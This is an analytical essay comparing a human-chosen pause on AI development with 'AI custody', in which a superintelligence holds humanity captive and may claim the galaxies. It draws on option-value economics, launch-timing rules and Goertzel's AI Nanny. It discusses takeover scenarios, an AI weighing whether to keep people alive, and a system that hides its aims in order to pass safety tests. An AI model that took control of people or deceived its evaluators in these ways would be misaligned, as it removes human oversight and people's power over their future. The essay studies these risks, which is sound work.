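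Humanity's long-run survival depends on its total accumulated risk. If the risk is 0.1% a year and shrinks by 2% of its current level each year, the yearly risks add up to about 5%, and humanity has about a 95% chance of surviving them all. If the risk first stays frozen at 0.1% a year for a century, the total rises to about 15%, and the chance of survival falls to 86%. If the risk stays frozen for good, the chance of survival falls to zero. In this illustration, a century in which the yearly risk is no higher than today's lowers the chance of a long future by almost a tenth.

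In the model, a catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable however fast the economy grows, if consumption adds a great deal to the risk and safety research quickly runs into diminishing returns. The decline in risk also assumes that somebody makes sensible decisions on behalf of everyone. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader of the 2019 draft objected that states build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear doesn't disappear when they get rich. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk.

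Later versions of *Existential Risk and Growth* depend less on wise government. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out that if each level of technology carries a certain yearly risk, faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each level. For example, a stage that lasts fifty years with a 0.1% yearly risk has a total risk of about 5%. Passing through it twice as fast would cut that to about 2.5%, even with no extra spending on safety. They conclude that speeding up all technology equally usually lowers the chance of ever suffering a catastrophe, unless policy fails in extreme ways or the acceleration adds risks of its own.

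In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that earlier work treated stagnation as perfectly safe, which it is not if any risky technology already exists. They find that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Any society growing more slowly than that could increase its consumption and reduce its total risk by speeding up.

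The argument is strongest against a complete freeze, which holds everyone at one level of technology for as long as it lasts. A pause on AI alone lets the rest of the economy keep growing, so people keep getting richer and more willing to pay for safety. If AI is unusually dangerous, delaying it while everything else advances might lower the total risk, even if delaying everything would raise it.

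The danger from superintelligence may also come mostly from building it rather than from living with it afterward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's January 2025 slides distinguish "state risk", which accumulates for as long as people remain in a dangerous condition, from "transition risk", which they run when they move from one condition to another. Moving through a dangerous condition faster reduces state risk. It doesn't reduce transition risk if each step carries a fixed danger, and it increases transition risk if hurried steps are more dangerous. For a freeze, h measures the extra state risk, and the hoped-for benefit is a lower transition risk when development resumes.

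A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* suggests that we may still be near the bottom of the risk curve. If the present risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better than continued growth. That would be a reason for a temporary freeze only if people used it to lower the peak, because they would still face the peak when they resumed. If they never resumed, they would avoid the peak but lose nearly everything beyond it.

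*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 paper to which Trammell contributed, concludes that some objections to that paper are strong and that it shouldn't change anyone's views much. That seems fair for the falling side of the curve, which rests on assumptions about how governments will behave. The claim that standing still doesn't make an unsafe world safe needs much weaker assumptions. But it doesn't establish how large h is, and a world with h at 1 in a million a year could stand still for a very long time with little risk.

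### Weighing delay against permanence

A pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the danger of building superintelligence by enough to outweigh both q and h. In the earlier case, a century of work would halve the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. If nothing else went wrong, that pause would be worthwhile for any q below about 5.3%. If people also faced all the dangers in the table, which together amount to a 3.6% loss, it would be worthwhile only for q below about 1.7%. With those dangers, a pause that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to end.

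The delay itself matters much less than the risk that a pause becomes permanent. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such pauses became permanent, the expected loss would equal the loss from 500,000 years of delay at Ord's rate. The risk from supervolcanoes and asteroids over a single century carries about the same expected loss. The gap is smaller if humanity has a shorter future. If it has a million years left on Earth, a century's delay would lose 1 part in 10,000 of that future, which equals the expected loss from a century of natural risk or from a 1 in 10,000 chance of never resuming.

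If people could go on to settle other galaxies, the delay from a century-long pause would reduce the expected value of the future only as much as a 1 in 50 million chance that the pause became permanent.

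## The value of being able to change course

A pause gives people a chance to learn more before they take a step they cannot undo. Two papers on the environment first worked out what that chance is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can justify restricting an activity that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would allow. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, reached a similar result independently. When one choice cannot be undone and knowledge will improve, keeping the other choice open has a value, called option value, that a comparison of average outcomes leaves out.

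### A forest that can be cleared only once

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the idea with a choice about a forest. A government can clear the forest for farming now, or leave it standing and decide later. The government knows what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest holds valuable genetic information. In the chapter's made-up figures, keeping the forest for good yields 320 if it holds such information and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later yields 140.

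Suppose the forest is equally likely to prove valuable or not, and clearing it at once would yield 200. A government that had to commit today would clear it, since keeping it for good yields only 190 on average. But a government that waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if not, which yields 230 on average. The extra 30 is the option value. It doesn't depend on the government disliking risk, and it would be zero if the government learned nothing by waiting.

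Option value is also easy to count twice, because a comparison of all the available strategies, including waiting, already includes it. It is not always large. The OECD found few attempts to measure it, and in one study of forests in Costa Rica, it justified more conservation but mattered less than questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

The forest example has only one irreversible outcome, but a decision about pausing technology has two, because a failed launch of superintelligence could destroy the future and a pause that never ends would forgo it. The OECD notes that climate policy has the same difficulty, since governments can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions or the climate they lose by not spending it. The argument therefore doesn't automatically favour waiting.

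The original results also concern all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to clear a forest. A complete freeze is such a choice, but AI development can be slowed by different amounts. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for staying flexible holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

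### A century of waiting, in numbers

Set humanity's potential at 1, and count a permanent freeze as worth nothing, which is nearly right for anyone who values the future by adding up lives. Suppose that resuming development at once carries a 20% risk of losing everything. Resuming is then worth 0.80. If people wait a century instead, research cuts that risk to 5%, but there is a 5% chance that they never resume and a 1% excess risk of irrecoverable disaster in the meantime. Waiting is worth

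0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.89.

The loss from the delay is too small to change this figure. If the only choices were resuming now and never resuming, resuming now would be better, with an expected value of 0.80. The option to wait and then resume therefore adds about 0.09.

All of that gain comes from what people learn. If they learned nothing and the risk stayed at 20%, waiting would be worth about 0.75, which is less than going ahead, because waiting exposes them to two extra dangers. That is still three-quarters of their potential, whereas a permanent freeze would leave them with almost none.

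The table varies the two least certain numbers and holds the excess risk at 1%. Waiting is better than resuming at once wherever the figure is above 0.80.

| Risk of resuming after a century | 1% chance of permanence | 5% | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 15% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 20% (nothing learned) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

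The two entries of 0.80 are 0.799 before rounding, so they are almost exact ties. If research cuts the risk to 5%, waiting is better only if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below about 15%. If that chance is 5%, waiting a century is better only if research cuts the risk to below about 15%.

### Binder's rule

A century was an arbitrary choice. Damon Binder's rule, which gave the best launch dates in the previous section, is that waiting is worthwhile as long as each extra year raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background risk, h, lowers the chance of surviving until the launch.

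Suppose the launch risk is r and research removes a share a of it each year. The chance of success, 1 − r, then rises by ar, which is a proportional gain of ar/(1 − r). Setting this equal to h gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

launch when r = h / (a + h).

If research cuts the risk of launching by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%.

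The formula can also include the chance that the pause becomes permanent, as part of the yearly loss from waiting. If this chance builds up steadily over the century in the worked example, it and the risk of disaster together cause a loss of about 0.06% a year. A steady fall in the launch risk from 20% to 5% means that it drops by about 1.4% of its current level each year. The best time to resume is after about 112 years, when the launch risk is 4.2%, but the result is hardly better than resuming after exactly a century.

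The rule has uncomfortable consequences. If the background risk never falls below some minimum, a society that waits forever will eventually be destroyed, so it should launch at some point, however dangerous that is. If research achieves nothing, it should launch immediately. Both conclusions assume that only the long future counts and that a society can't have one without superintelligence. A society that could make itself safe by other means would have much less reason to risk a launch.

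Under the rule, the best time to launch also depends on whose survival counts. A government that fears destruction in a war may care more about its own survival than humanity's. If it puts its risk of destruction at 1% a year, and research still cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, it should launch when the launch risk is about 9%, although humanity should wait until that risk is 1%. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could then do harm. A technique that cut the launch risk from 12% to 8% would make the technology safer, but it might also persuade that government to launch.

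### Whether waiting teaches anything

Nobody knows how productive research on AI safety will be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies the consequences of this uncertainty, using a model of an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, building stronger AI, and safety research. In the scenario, whose main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Regulators want to cap the monthly risk and have the company finish no more than a year late, so that a rival doesn't overtake it.

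To stay under the cap, safety research has to reduce the danger from the most advanced model by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. This would take just over 17 of the 30 available months if the company used all its computing power for it and research were as productive as the scenario assumes. If research were only half as productive, no plan could keep both promises. When research is productive enough, the company can spend the first months on safety alone and then follow its original schedule with the larger supply of chips it has by then. The most cautious version of that plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe.

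These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much a regulator has to assume to promise both safety and a short delay. Planners of a century-long pause would have to assume as much, but they would be guessing how productive research will be under conditions nobody has seen.

The value of waiting also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. For example, people can survey a forest's species without cutting it down. If most of what people need to know comes from studying advanced AI itself, a complete freeze keeps the choice open, but people learn little about how to make it.

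*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about when companies should adopt AI, describes an option between adopting a system and simply waiting. A company can pay for a limited trial to learn about the system without committing to it. A pause that let researchers study existing systems under guard, but not build stronger ones, would be a trial of this sort. It would probably cost more to police than a complete halt, because enforcers would have to distinguish study from development.

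### Acting on evidence

Binder's rule gives a date because it assumes that people know the launch risk and how fast it is falling. Bostrom drops that assumption in the last of his models. There he separates two effects of safety work, which makes a system less dangerous and also helps people learn how dangerous it is.

The model starts with an AI system that is ready to launch. The chance that launching it would be catastrophic is unknown, but is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work reduces this risk quickly at first and then more slowly. Each time it removes another fifth of the remaining risk, researchers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80% risk is therefore much more likely to fail than one with a 5% risk.

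Even one such test would be informative. The average risk before any test is 50%. If researchers ran one before doing any safety work, a failure would raise their estimate to about 80% and a pass would lower it to about 20%. The tests are much less useful for distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Bostrom calculates the best decision for each date and each record of passes and failures, working backwards from the last date. Under the resulting policy, people launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and keep working on it if it keeps failing. He finds that this policy always does better in expectation than the best fixed pause people could choose without tests, sometimes because they wait less and sometimes because they launch more safely. Unless the system was very risky to begin with, they usually launch within a year or two, partly because the model counts only people now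 alive, some of whom die during the wait. The percentage gains from testing are small, which he attributes to his assumption that tests are few and not very sensitive.

The worked example shows the same advantage for people who care about the whole future. Suppose the 20% risk is an average, with a 75% chance that the true risk is 5% and a 25% chance that it is 65%, and that a century of research would reduce the 65% risk to 5%. If people could find out the true risk at the start, they would resume at once if it was 5% and wait a century if it was 65%. That policy is worth 0.94, compared with 0.89 for waiting a century in either case.

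With tests like Bostrom's, people would have to be more careful. One pass lowers the estimated risk from 20% to about 12%. Resuming would then be worth 0.88, slightly less than waiting. A second pass lowers the risk to under 8%, which makes resuming worth about 0.92. With two quick tests, the best policy is to resume after two passes and otherwise wait, which is worth about 0.915. This assumes that the second test is independent of the first. A system that had learned to hide its aims might pass both, and people would learn very little from the second pass.

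Gan cites a related result by Koh and Sanguanmoo, who find that a speed limit on a new technology gives the best worst-case guarantee if it adapts to what people learn about the dangers.

By this measure, information alone has surprisingly little value. If people learned that a launch would certainly fail and that no work could fix it, they could only choose between launching, which would destroy their future, and freezing, which would give it up. Those outcomes are very different for the people alive at the time, but nearly the same for the long-term total. The tests are valuable because they show where more work is needed and where it isn't.

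### If later deciders choose badly

Some people use option value to argue that preventing extinction should come first. They say that even if we aren't sure humanity's future will be good, we should keep civilisation going, because our descendants will know more and could still choose to end it, whereas extinction can't be reversed.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the worst futures are the ones in which nobody would use the option. If people in a terrible future could reflect carefully and act together, it would probably not be terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same point in more detail in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, although they favour reducing extinction risk for other reasons. They argue that people who would decline on moral grounds to settle space would probably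 have settled it fairly well anyway, and they expect most of the harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, including misaligned AI, who would never decline. A passage quoted in the post adds that settlements spread across space might be too far apart to agree on anything.

A commenter on the post notes that keeping options open also leaves open the possibility of losing control. But one critic quoted in the post thinks option value should still raise the priority of preventing extinction "quite a bit", partly because later generations will know more about the world.

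The objection applies to a pause too, since all the benefits of pausing depend on a decision that others will make a century later. Suppose they might ignore the research findings and resume with the original 20% risk. Waiting would still be better than resuming now if the chance that they would use the research well were above about 34%. But if careless successors would resume with a 50% risk, perhaps because they were racing one another, that chance would have to be at least 78%.

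People's values might also change during a pause. If a later generation resumed safely but used the future for purposes that the generation that paused would consider about 10% less worthwhile on average, the earlier generation would have done about as well to go ahead at once. Someone who expects large changes in values might therefore prefer not to pause. But values can also change because people learn, as when societies gave up slavery, and allowing time for that is part of the reason to wait. Values would also keep changing without a pause, so only the extra change a pause causes counts against pausing.

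The objection is weaker against a pause than against the argument about extinction. Somebody has to decide about superintelligence, now or later, and the people who would decide now are companies and governments racing each other. A critic of the pause therefore has to show that those who would decide later would probably do worse. That could easily happen if the body enforcing the pause became the only one entitled to end it, or if the first country to break the pause was the most reckless.

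### Who holds the option in AI custody

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from research on business strategy that a choice made in stages is a useful option only if the holder has a credible right, a limit on what they can lose, and a real choice to make later. People in a pause meet these conditions only in part. They can resume if their institutions let them, but a pause that might become permanent puts no limit on their loss.

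Under AI custody, people meet none of these conditions. The AI can release them, keep them or kill them, and it loses very little by postponing the decision. It holds the choice over people, as the government does over the forest it owns.

The value of keeping options open might be one reason for an AI to keep people alive. Killing everyone is irreversible, sparing them would use a tiny share of the AI's resources, and it might later find living people useful, perhaps as something to study. An AI that was unsure about this would have a reason to wait even if it did not care about them. But this protection would last only as long as the uncertainty. After that, people's survival would depend on what the AI had concluded.

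What the AI learns helps the people it holds only if its aims give it some reason to use the knowledge for them. These people might also learn a great deal themselves, and over a century in custody they might work out how to build superintelligence with a 5% risk, or none. But if they had a 10% chance of ever being free to try, their future would still be worth at most 0.10, and less if the AI had taken some of the galaxies by then.

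## How much of the difference is due to revisability alone

People in AI custody can lose both the ability to resume development and whatever share of the galaxies the AI has taken by the time they might have used them. People who pause lose neither. Varying the ability to resume while holding the share of galaxies lost constant shows how much of the difference comes from that ability alone.

### Four combinations

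Suppose that humanity's potential is 1, that a freeze people can end lasts exactly a century without disaster, and that a freeze they can't end lasts forever and leaves them with nothing. As before, c is the share of the reachable universe that an AI has permanently taken. Suppose for now that nothing the AI does there has value. The table shows the share of humanity's potential lost in each combination. The figures follow from these assumptions, not from any published estimate.

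| | Reachable universe unclaimed | AI has claimed a share c |
|---|---|---|
| People can resume | about 0 | c |
| People can't resume | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary pause is in the top left. Its century of delay loses 1 part in 50 million at Ord's rate, which is small enough to ignore here. Custody under an expanding AI is in the bottom right. In the bottom left, people enter a freeze that nobody can lift, and the galaxies stay empty. In the top right, an AI releases its captives after a century, but by then it has taken part of the universe.

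The value of revisability depends on whether we remove it from a pause or add it to custody. If people could no longer end a pause, the loss would rise from about 0 to 1, which is the whole difference between a pause and custody. If people in custody could leave, the loss would fall from 1 to c, the share of the reachable universe the AI had claimed. They would recover 1 − c, or 1% if the AI had claimed 99%.

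Both answers are right. The value people keep is their ability to resume multiplied by what is left to resume for. Making a pause irreversible therefore loses everything, because everything was still there, while making AI custody reversible recovers only what the AI has left.

The same applies to the loss of galaxies. It amounts to c for people who can resume technological development and nothing for people who can't, because people who can never leave Earth have no use for other galaxies.

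Which question matters depends on the decision. People drafting a treaty to pause AI start from the top left, where the ability to resume is worth everything. People deciding what to ask of an AI that already controls the world start from the bottom right, where that ability is worth little unless the AI also leaves the stars untouched.

### Splitting the loss between two causes

Anyone who wants a single figure for revisability has to combine the two answers. Lenders face a similar problem when they explain why they refused someone a loan. Suppose a bank turns down anyone who has a low income or a record of missed payments, and an applicant has both. Fixing either problem alone would not have got them the loan, but it would be odd to say that neither mattered. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) handles such cases by comparing a refused applicant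 with an accepted one. It measures the effect of each factor twice, once with the other factor at the refused applicant's level and once with it at the accepted applicant's level, and averages the two results.

The method goes back to Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players in a game. For the freezes, the calculation is short. Taking away the ability to resume causes a loss of 1 if it happens before the AI claims its share, and a further loss of 1 − c if it happens afterwards. The average is

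revisability's part = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − c) = 1 − c/2.

The AI's claim causes a loss of c if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is the average, c/2. The two shares add up to 1, which is the whole difference between a pause and custody.

| Share the AI has claimed (c) | Lost if a pause can't end | Recovered if people in custody can leave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
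| 10% | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 99% | 100% | 1% | 50.5% |
| All but a billionth | 100% | 0.0000001% | 50% |

By this measure, revisability accounts for all of the difference if the AI claims nothing, and for at least half in every other case. The bottom rows are probably more realistic for an AI that expands at all.

The order of changes is also a problem in other fields. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend the same averaging to economists, whose models usually contain causes that affect one another. According to their note, it is the only method with all four of these properties: the parts add up to the total, the order of the changes makes no difference, a factor that never changes the outcome is assigned a share of zero, and the parts scale and add in the same way as the outcomes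 they explain.

If the AI claims no galaxies, its claim changes nothing and must get a share of zero. If it claims them all, losing the galaxies and losing the exit have identical effects, since either one is enough to lose everything, so each must get half. Because the parts add up in the same way as the outcomes, someone unsure about c can use its average. For example, if the AI is as likely to claim every galaxy as to claim none, revisability accounts for 75% of the difference, the same as if the AI were certain to claim half.

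Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, describes an equivalent method, which works out each cause's separate effect and then shares their interaction equally. In one of his examples, 14 influences on the climate, such as carbon dioxide, methane and volcanic eruptions, raise a measure of warming above 2°C by 141 units. Their separate effects add up to only 109 units, and the other 32 come from their interactions.

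The causes in that example reinforce one another, whereas the two causes in custody overlap. Starting from a pause, closing the exit loses 1 and claiming the galaxies loses c. These add up to 1 + c, but the total loss cannot exceed 1, so the interaction is −c. Splitting it equally gives the same shares as before, 1 − c/2 for closing the exit and c/2 for claiming the galaxies.

The 75% figure is the share of the gap between the two worlds attributed to revisability, by a convention that gives both orders of events equal weight. Nobody can use it to make a decision, because no treaty clause or concession from an AI would save 75% of the future. The two original answers are better guides to action, because each describes a change that somebody might actually make.

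### When the exit is uncertain

The 75% figure assumes that people who pause will always be able to resume and that people in custody will never get out. In practice, neither is certain. Suppose a pause has a 5% chance of becoming permanent, as in the century-long pause discussed earlier, and people in custody have a 10% chance of getting out. If the AI claims half the galaxies, people who pause can expect to keep 95% of their potential and people in custody 5%. Averaging over the two orders, revisability then accounts for about 71% of the difference.

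If the AI claims 99%, revisability's share of the difference falls from 50.5% to about 45%, and the claim becomes the larger cause. A small chance of release makes the galaxies matter more, because people might then have used them. Someone who thinks custody will probably end should therefore worry more about the galaxies the AI claims than about how it keeps people in custody.

The value of the AI's own civilisation also affects the split. Suppose the AI takes every galaxy and creates half as much value from each as people would have. To a total utilitarian, custody then loses half of the potential rather than all of it. Taking the galaxies does harm equal to half the potential if people could have used them, and an equal amount of good if they couldn't, because the galaxies would otherwise have stayed empty. These effects cancel, so revisability accounts for the whole difference.

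If the AI's civilisation is worth nine-tenths as much as a human one, the difference between a pause and custody shrinks to 0.1. The part due to revisability is still 0.5, and the part due to the AI's claim is −0.4. Revisability would then explain 500% of the difference, which would be a strange figure to report, and Audoly and colleagues warn that percentages can mislead when a part is negative. The sensible reading is that a freeze nobody can end still loses a great deal, but an AI able to fill the galaxies with something valuable makes up for most of the loss.

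### Who enforces the freeze, and how people live in it

Custody differs from a pause in other ways, most obviously in that an AI is in charge. Suppose human police enforce one permanent freeze and an AI that stays on Earth enforces another. People live equally well in both, and nobody ever leaves or settles another star. On any view that adds up all future value, the two freezes lose the same amount, so none of the loss comes from having an AI in charge instead of the police.

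The enforcer's identity still matters because it affects the other two features. An AI is more likely than a police force to claim the galaxies, and people would find it harder to remove. The enforcer's identity could also affect how many people survive. But once the chance of exit, the share taken and the risk of disaster are known, who the enforcer is makes no further difference to the total.

The loss from a permanent freeze also depends on the value of what its enforcers do with the stars. If a human elite banned technology for everyone else and settled the galaxies itself, a total utilitarian would count the settlers' lives like any others and might see little loss. But the people left behind would have lost the same freedom and the same galaxies as people in AI custody.

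The quality of life during the freeze barely affects the total either. By Bostrom's cautious figures, a century's delay loses 10^23 lives, while only 10^10 people live through the freeze. If all of their lives were worthless instead of good, the loss from the delay would grow by about a ten-trillionth. If the freeze were permanent, the difference between comfortable lives and worthless ones would be about a ten-trillionth of the whole potential.

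Those fractions depend on people settling space. If people would never have left Earth, about as many of them might live with or without a permanent freeze, and the comparison would depend mostly on how good their lives were. A freeze in which lives were a tenth as good as they might have been would lose 90% of the value, and one in which lives were worse than not existing would lose more than all of it.

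Some people care about custody for reasons that a calculation of total value leaves out. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) examines an argument that people should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist, because it would be their master. The argument draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's view that being free means nobody has the power to interfere in your choices in ways you don't control. A horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes is not free in this sense, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment. Governments can avoid being masters only because citizens can check their power, as a last resort by overthrowing them.

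On that view, revisability is valuable even if nobody uses it. An AI that kept people in comfort for a century and then let them go would still have dominated them for that century, regardless of how many galaxies it took. A human government that nobody could remove would also dominate people, but a pause that people could vote to end would not.

Luck replies that the argument proves too much, because it also applies to an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God, who could interfere in people's lives whenever he chose and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who would be glad if such a God existed must therefore reject some step of the argument, and Luck suggests that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. Some people don't find the idea repellent, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who has said that people want to be the family pet.

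The comparison with God helps only if the AI is good. An AI custodian that froze human technology as a precaution against rivals would not be friendly in Luck's sense, and people would have no reason to trust it with the power he discusses. But his reply weakens the claim that captivity is equally bad whatever the captor is like.

### Four hard cases

Real freezes might not fit the four combinations neatly. In every case in the next table, people cannot end the freeze at will, yet the losses range from almost nothing to nearly everything. The figures include only delay at Ord's rate and permanent loss. They leave out disasters during the wait and the small value of life under a permanent freeze.

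| Case | Does the freeze end? | Are the galaxies still open? | Share of potential lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI caretaker that leaves after 200 years | Yes | Yes | 1 in 25 million |
| Human treaty with no way out | No | Yes | nearly all |
| Custody for a million years, AI stays home | Yes | Yes | 1 in 5,000 |
| Custody for a million years, AI expands | Yes | No | nearly all |
| Human freeze, lost knowledge recovered after 10,000 years | Yes | Yes | 1 in 500,000 |
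| Human freeze, knowledge lost for good | No | Yes | nearly all |

For the total, then, whether a freeze ends matters much more than who ends it. The power to end a freeze is valuable mainly because it makes the freeze more likely to end, and to end at a better time.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched the idea of a caretaker with a fixed term for a general audience in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) and for philosophers in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The "Singularity" is the point at which AI begins to exceed human understanding. Goertzel proposed that people build an AI somewhat smarter than themselves, connect it to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and have it restrain dangerous technology while they work out how to go further safely.

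The goals of Goertzel's proposed AI would include abolishing disease and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly becoming more intelligent, or doing things that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about them. It would have to listen when thoughtful people suggested that it had misunderstood its instructions. It would also have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary.

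His argument has five premises. People can't practically halt technological progress. As it continues, smaller groups with less money will be able to do more damage, and people will be less able to keep watch over them. Building a caretaker is much easier than building a superintelligence that would reliably turn out well. The last premise is a value judgement that a permanent or very long limit on new technology would be undesirable. The 2012 paper also considers a caretaker that puts off the Singularity for ever, but building one would be undesirable by the last premise.

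If the AI Nanny worked as Goertzel intends, it would be a form of AI custody but would lose only 1 part in 25 million of the potential. Its goals don't include settling space, so the galaxies would still be available to settle after 200 years.

But people could not end its rule early. Goertzel considers the case where they find a safe way to build superintelligence after 20 years and must wait another 180, and he replies that a little patience is a virtue. At Ord's rate, the extra wait would lose only 1 part in 28 million. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that people might discover a fatal flaw soon after switching it on and be "unable to undo our mistake".

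The fixed date could also arrive too soon. Suppose that handing over control after 200 years carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, and another 200 years of research would cut it to 5%. People who could not extend the term would lose an expected 15% of their potential, about four million times as much as they would lose by waiting 180 years too long. Revisability includes the freedom to extend a freeze as well as the freedom to leave it, and here the freedom to extend it is worth far more. Goertzel allows for this, since people could relaunch the caretaker for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for stepping down.

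Each relaunch of the caretaker would bring back the risk that it never leaves. If that risk were 1% per term, it would be almost 5% over five terms, while a thousand years of delay would lose 1 part in 5 million. The caretaker's instructions could also conflict, because it would have to let people develop a more intelligent successor even though that successor might threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.

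Much depends on whether a trustworthy caretaker would be easier to build than a trustworthy superintelligence. Goertzel thinks it would be, because a caretaker wouldn't have to keep its goals intact while rewriting itself into something vastly smarter. The Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI* entry cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who object that making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, a caretaker would gain people little time, because they would need most of the answers before switching it on.

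If power passed to a successor AI after the 200 years, rather than back to people, the freeze would end, but no one on Earth would be able to revise what came next. Whether humanity kept its potential would depend on that successor, and therefore on what people had learned during the freeze.

### A treaty with no way out

The second hard case is the cleanest test of revisability, because it differs from an ordinary pause only in whether it can end. Every country joins freely, for good reasons, and expects to resume development one day. The treaty's enforcers are decent, and life is as good as in any other pause. But the treaty includes no workable way to end the pause, and enforcement never fails.

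Like custody under an expanding AI, this treaty loses nearly all of the future's value. If the AI's civilisation had any positive value, the treaty would be worse than custody on the total view, because the galaxies would stay empty.

The assumption that enforcement never fails is strong if people do the enforcing, but weaker if loyal AI systems do. Forethought suggests that a regime could keep replacing these systems with new copies of a model it trusts.

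A treaty can also have a repeal procedure that is close to useless. Suppose AI systems enforce a ban that 190 countries can lift only by a unanimous annual vote, and each country independently has a 90% chance of voting to lift it. The chance that all 190 agree is about 1 in 500 million each year. The expected loss from delay would be about 9% of humanity's potential, or 19% if people died out when the sun made Earth uninhabitable in a billion years. If two-thirds of the countries were enough, the ban would almost certainly end at the first vote.

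Real countries would read the same research and pressure one another, so their votes would not be independent, and the last few holdouts would probably give way well before 500 million years had passed. But one government that profited from the ban could block a unanimous vote for as long as that government lasted. The draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares has the same weakness, but no incorruptible enforcer. A treaty with such an enforcer would need to be much easier to end.

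### A million years in custody

If an AI held humanity captive for a million years and then released it, the captivity would span some 40,000 generations and last far longer than any human institution has. If the AI had left the stars alone, humanity would lose 1 part in 5,000 of its potential through delay. On the total view, that loss is one-fiftieth of the expected loss from a freely chosen pause with a 1% chance of never ending.

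Many people will take this as a reason to distrust the total view, and Pettit's account of freedom explains some of their discomfort. People who agree to a pause with a 1% chance of becoming permanent at least choose that risk, whereas the 40,000 generations have no choice. The comparison also assumes that the custody is certain to end, which nobody living under it could know.

If a freeze lasted a million years, it would matter whether humans or an AI enforced it, because supervolcanoes, asteroids and other natural catastrophes could wipe people out in that time. At Ord's estimate of the natural risk, about 1 in a million a year, people without protection would have only a 37% chance of surviving. An AI that could deflect asteroids and feed people through years of darkness might remove most of that risk. A freeze enforced by humans would therefore lose about 63% of the potential, unless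 people learned to protect themselves with the technology they already had.

If the AI had expanded into space, the date of release would hardly matter. After a million years, its ships would not have reached the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, but they would keep their lead over equally fast ships launched from Earth.

If the AI's ships flew at 99% of the speed of the ships that people launched on release, people would overtake them about 100 million light-years out. Less than a millionth of the reachable universe lies within that distance, so people could get to nearly all the rest first. But an AI that had mastered the technology would probably not leave its ships even 1% slower than they could be, and it might not let anyone overtake them. The share it takes depends far more on these choices than on how long it keeps people captive.

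### Forgetting how to resume

In the last case, nobody stops people from resuming, but they no longer know how. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a collapse of this kind that AI might cause, in which humans survive but permanently lose the conditions they would need to rebuild. A society that froze its technology for long enough could end up in the same position without any collapse.

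A loss of knowledge is as bad as a treaty with no way out only if the loss is permanent. If people needed 10,000 years to work everything out again, roughly the time from the first farms to the present, the delay would lose 1/500,000 of their potential. People can probably recover lost skills, as the United States did when it relearned how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. The greater danger may be that earlier generations would have used up the ores and fuels that were easy to extract. A 1% chance that nobody could ever rebuild would be an expected loss 5,000 times as large as the loss from the 10,000-year delay.

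This case also shows a weakness in any single figure for revisability. The ability to resume has at least two components, permission and knowledge, and an AI custodian might take away both, along with every galaxy. Any one of these three losses would be enough to lose everything, so Shapley's method attributes a third of the total loss to each, and two-thirds to permission and knowledge together. If they are counted as one feature, they get half. The economists' version of the method follows Guillermo Owen's extension, which groups related causes. It would give the pair half and split that equally between them, but somebody still has to decide which causes belong together.

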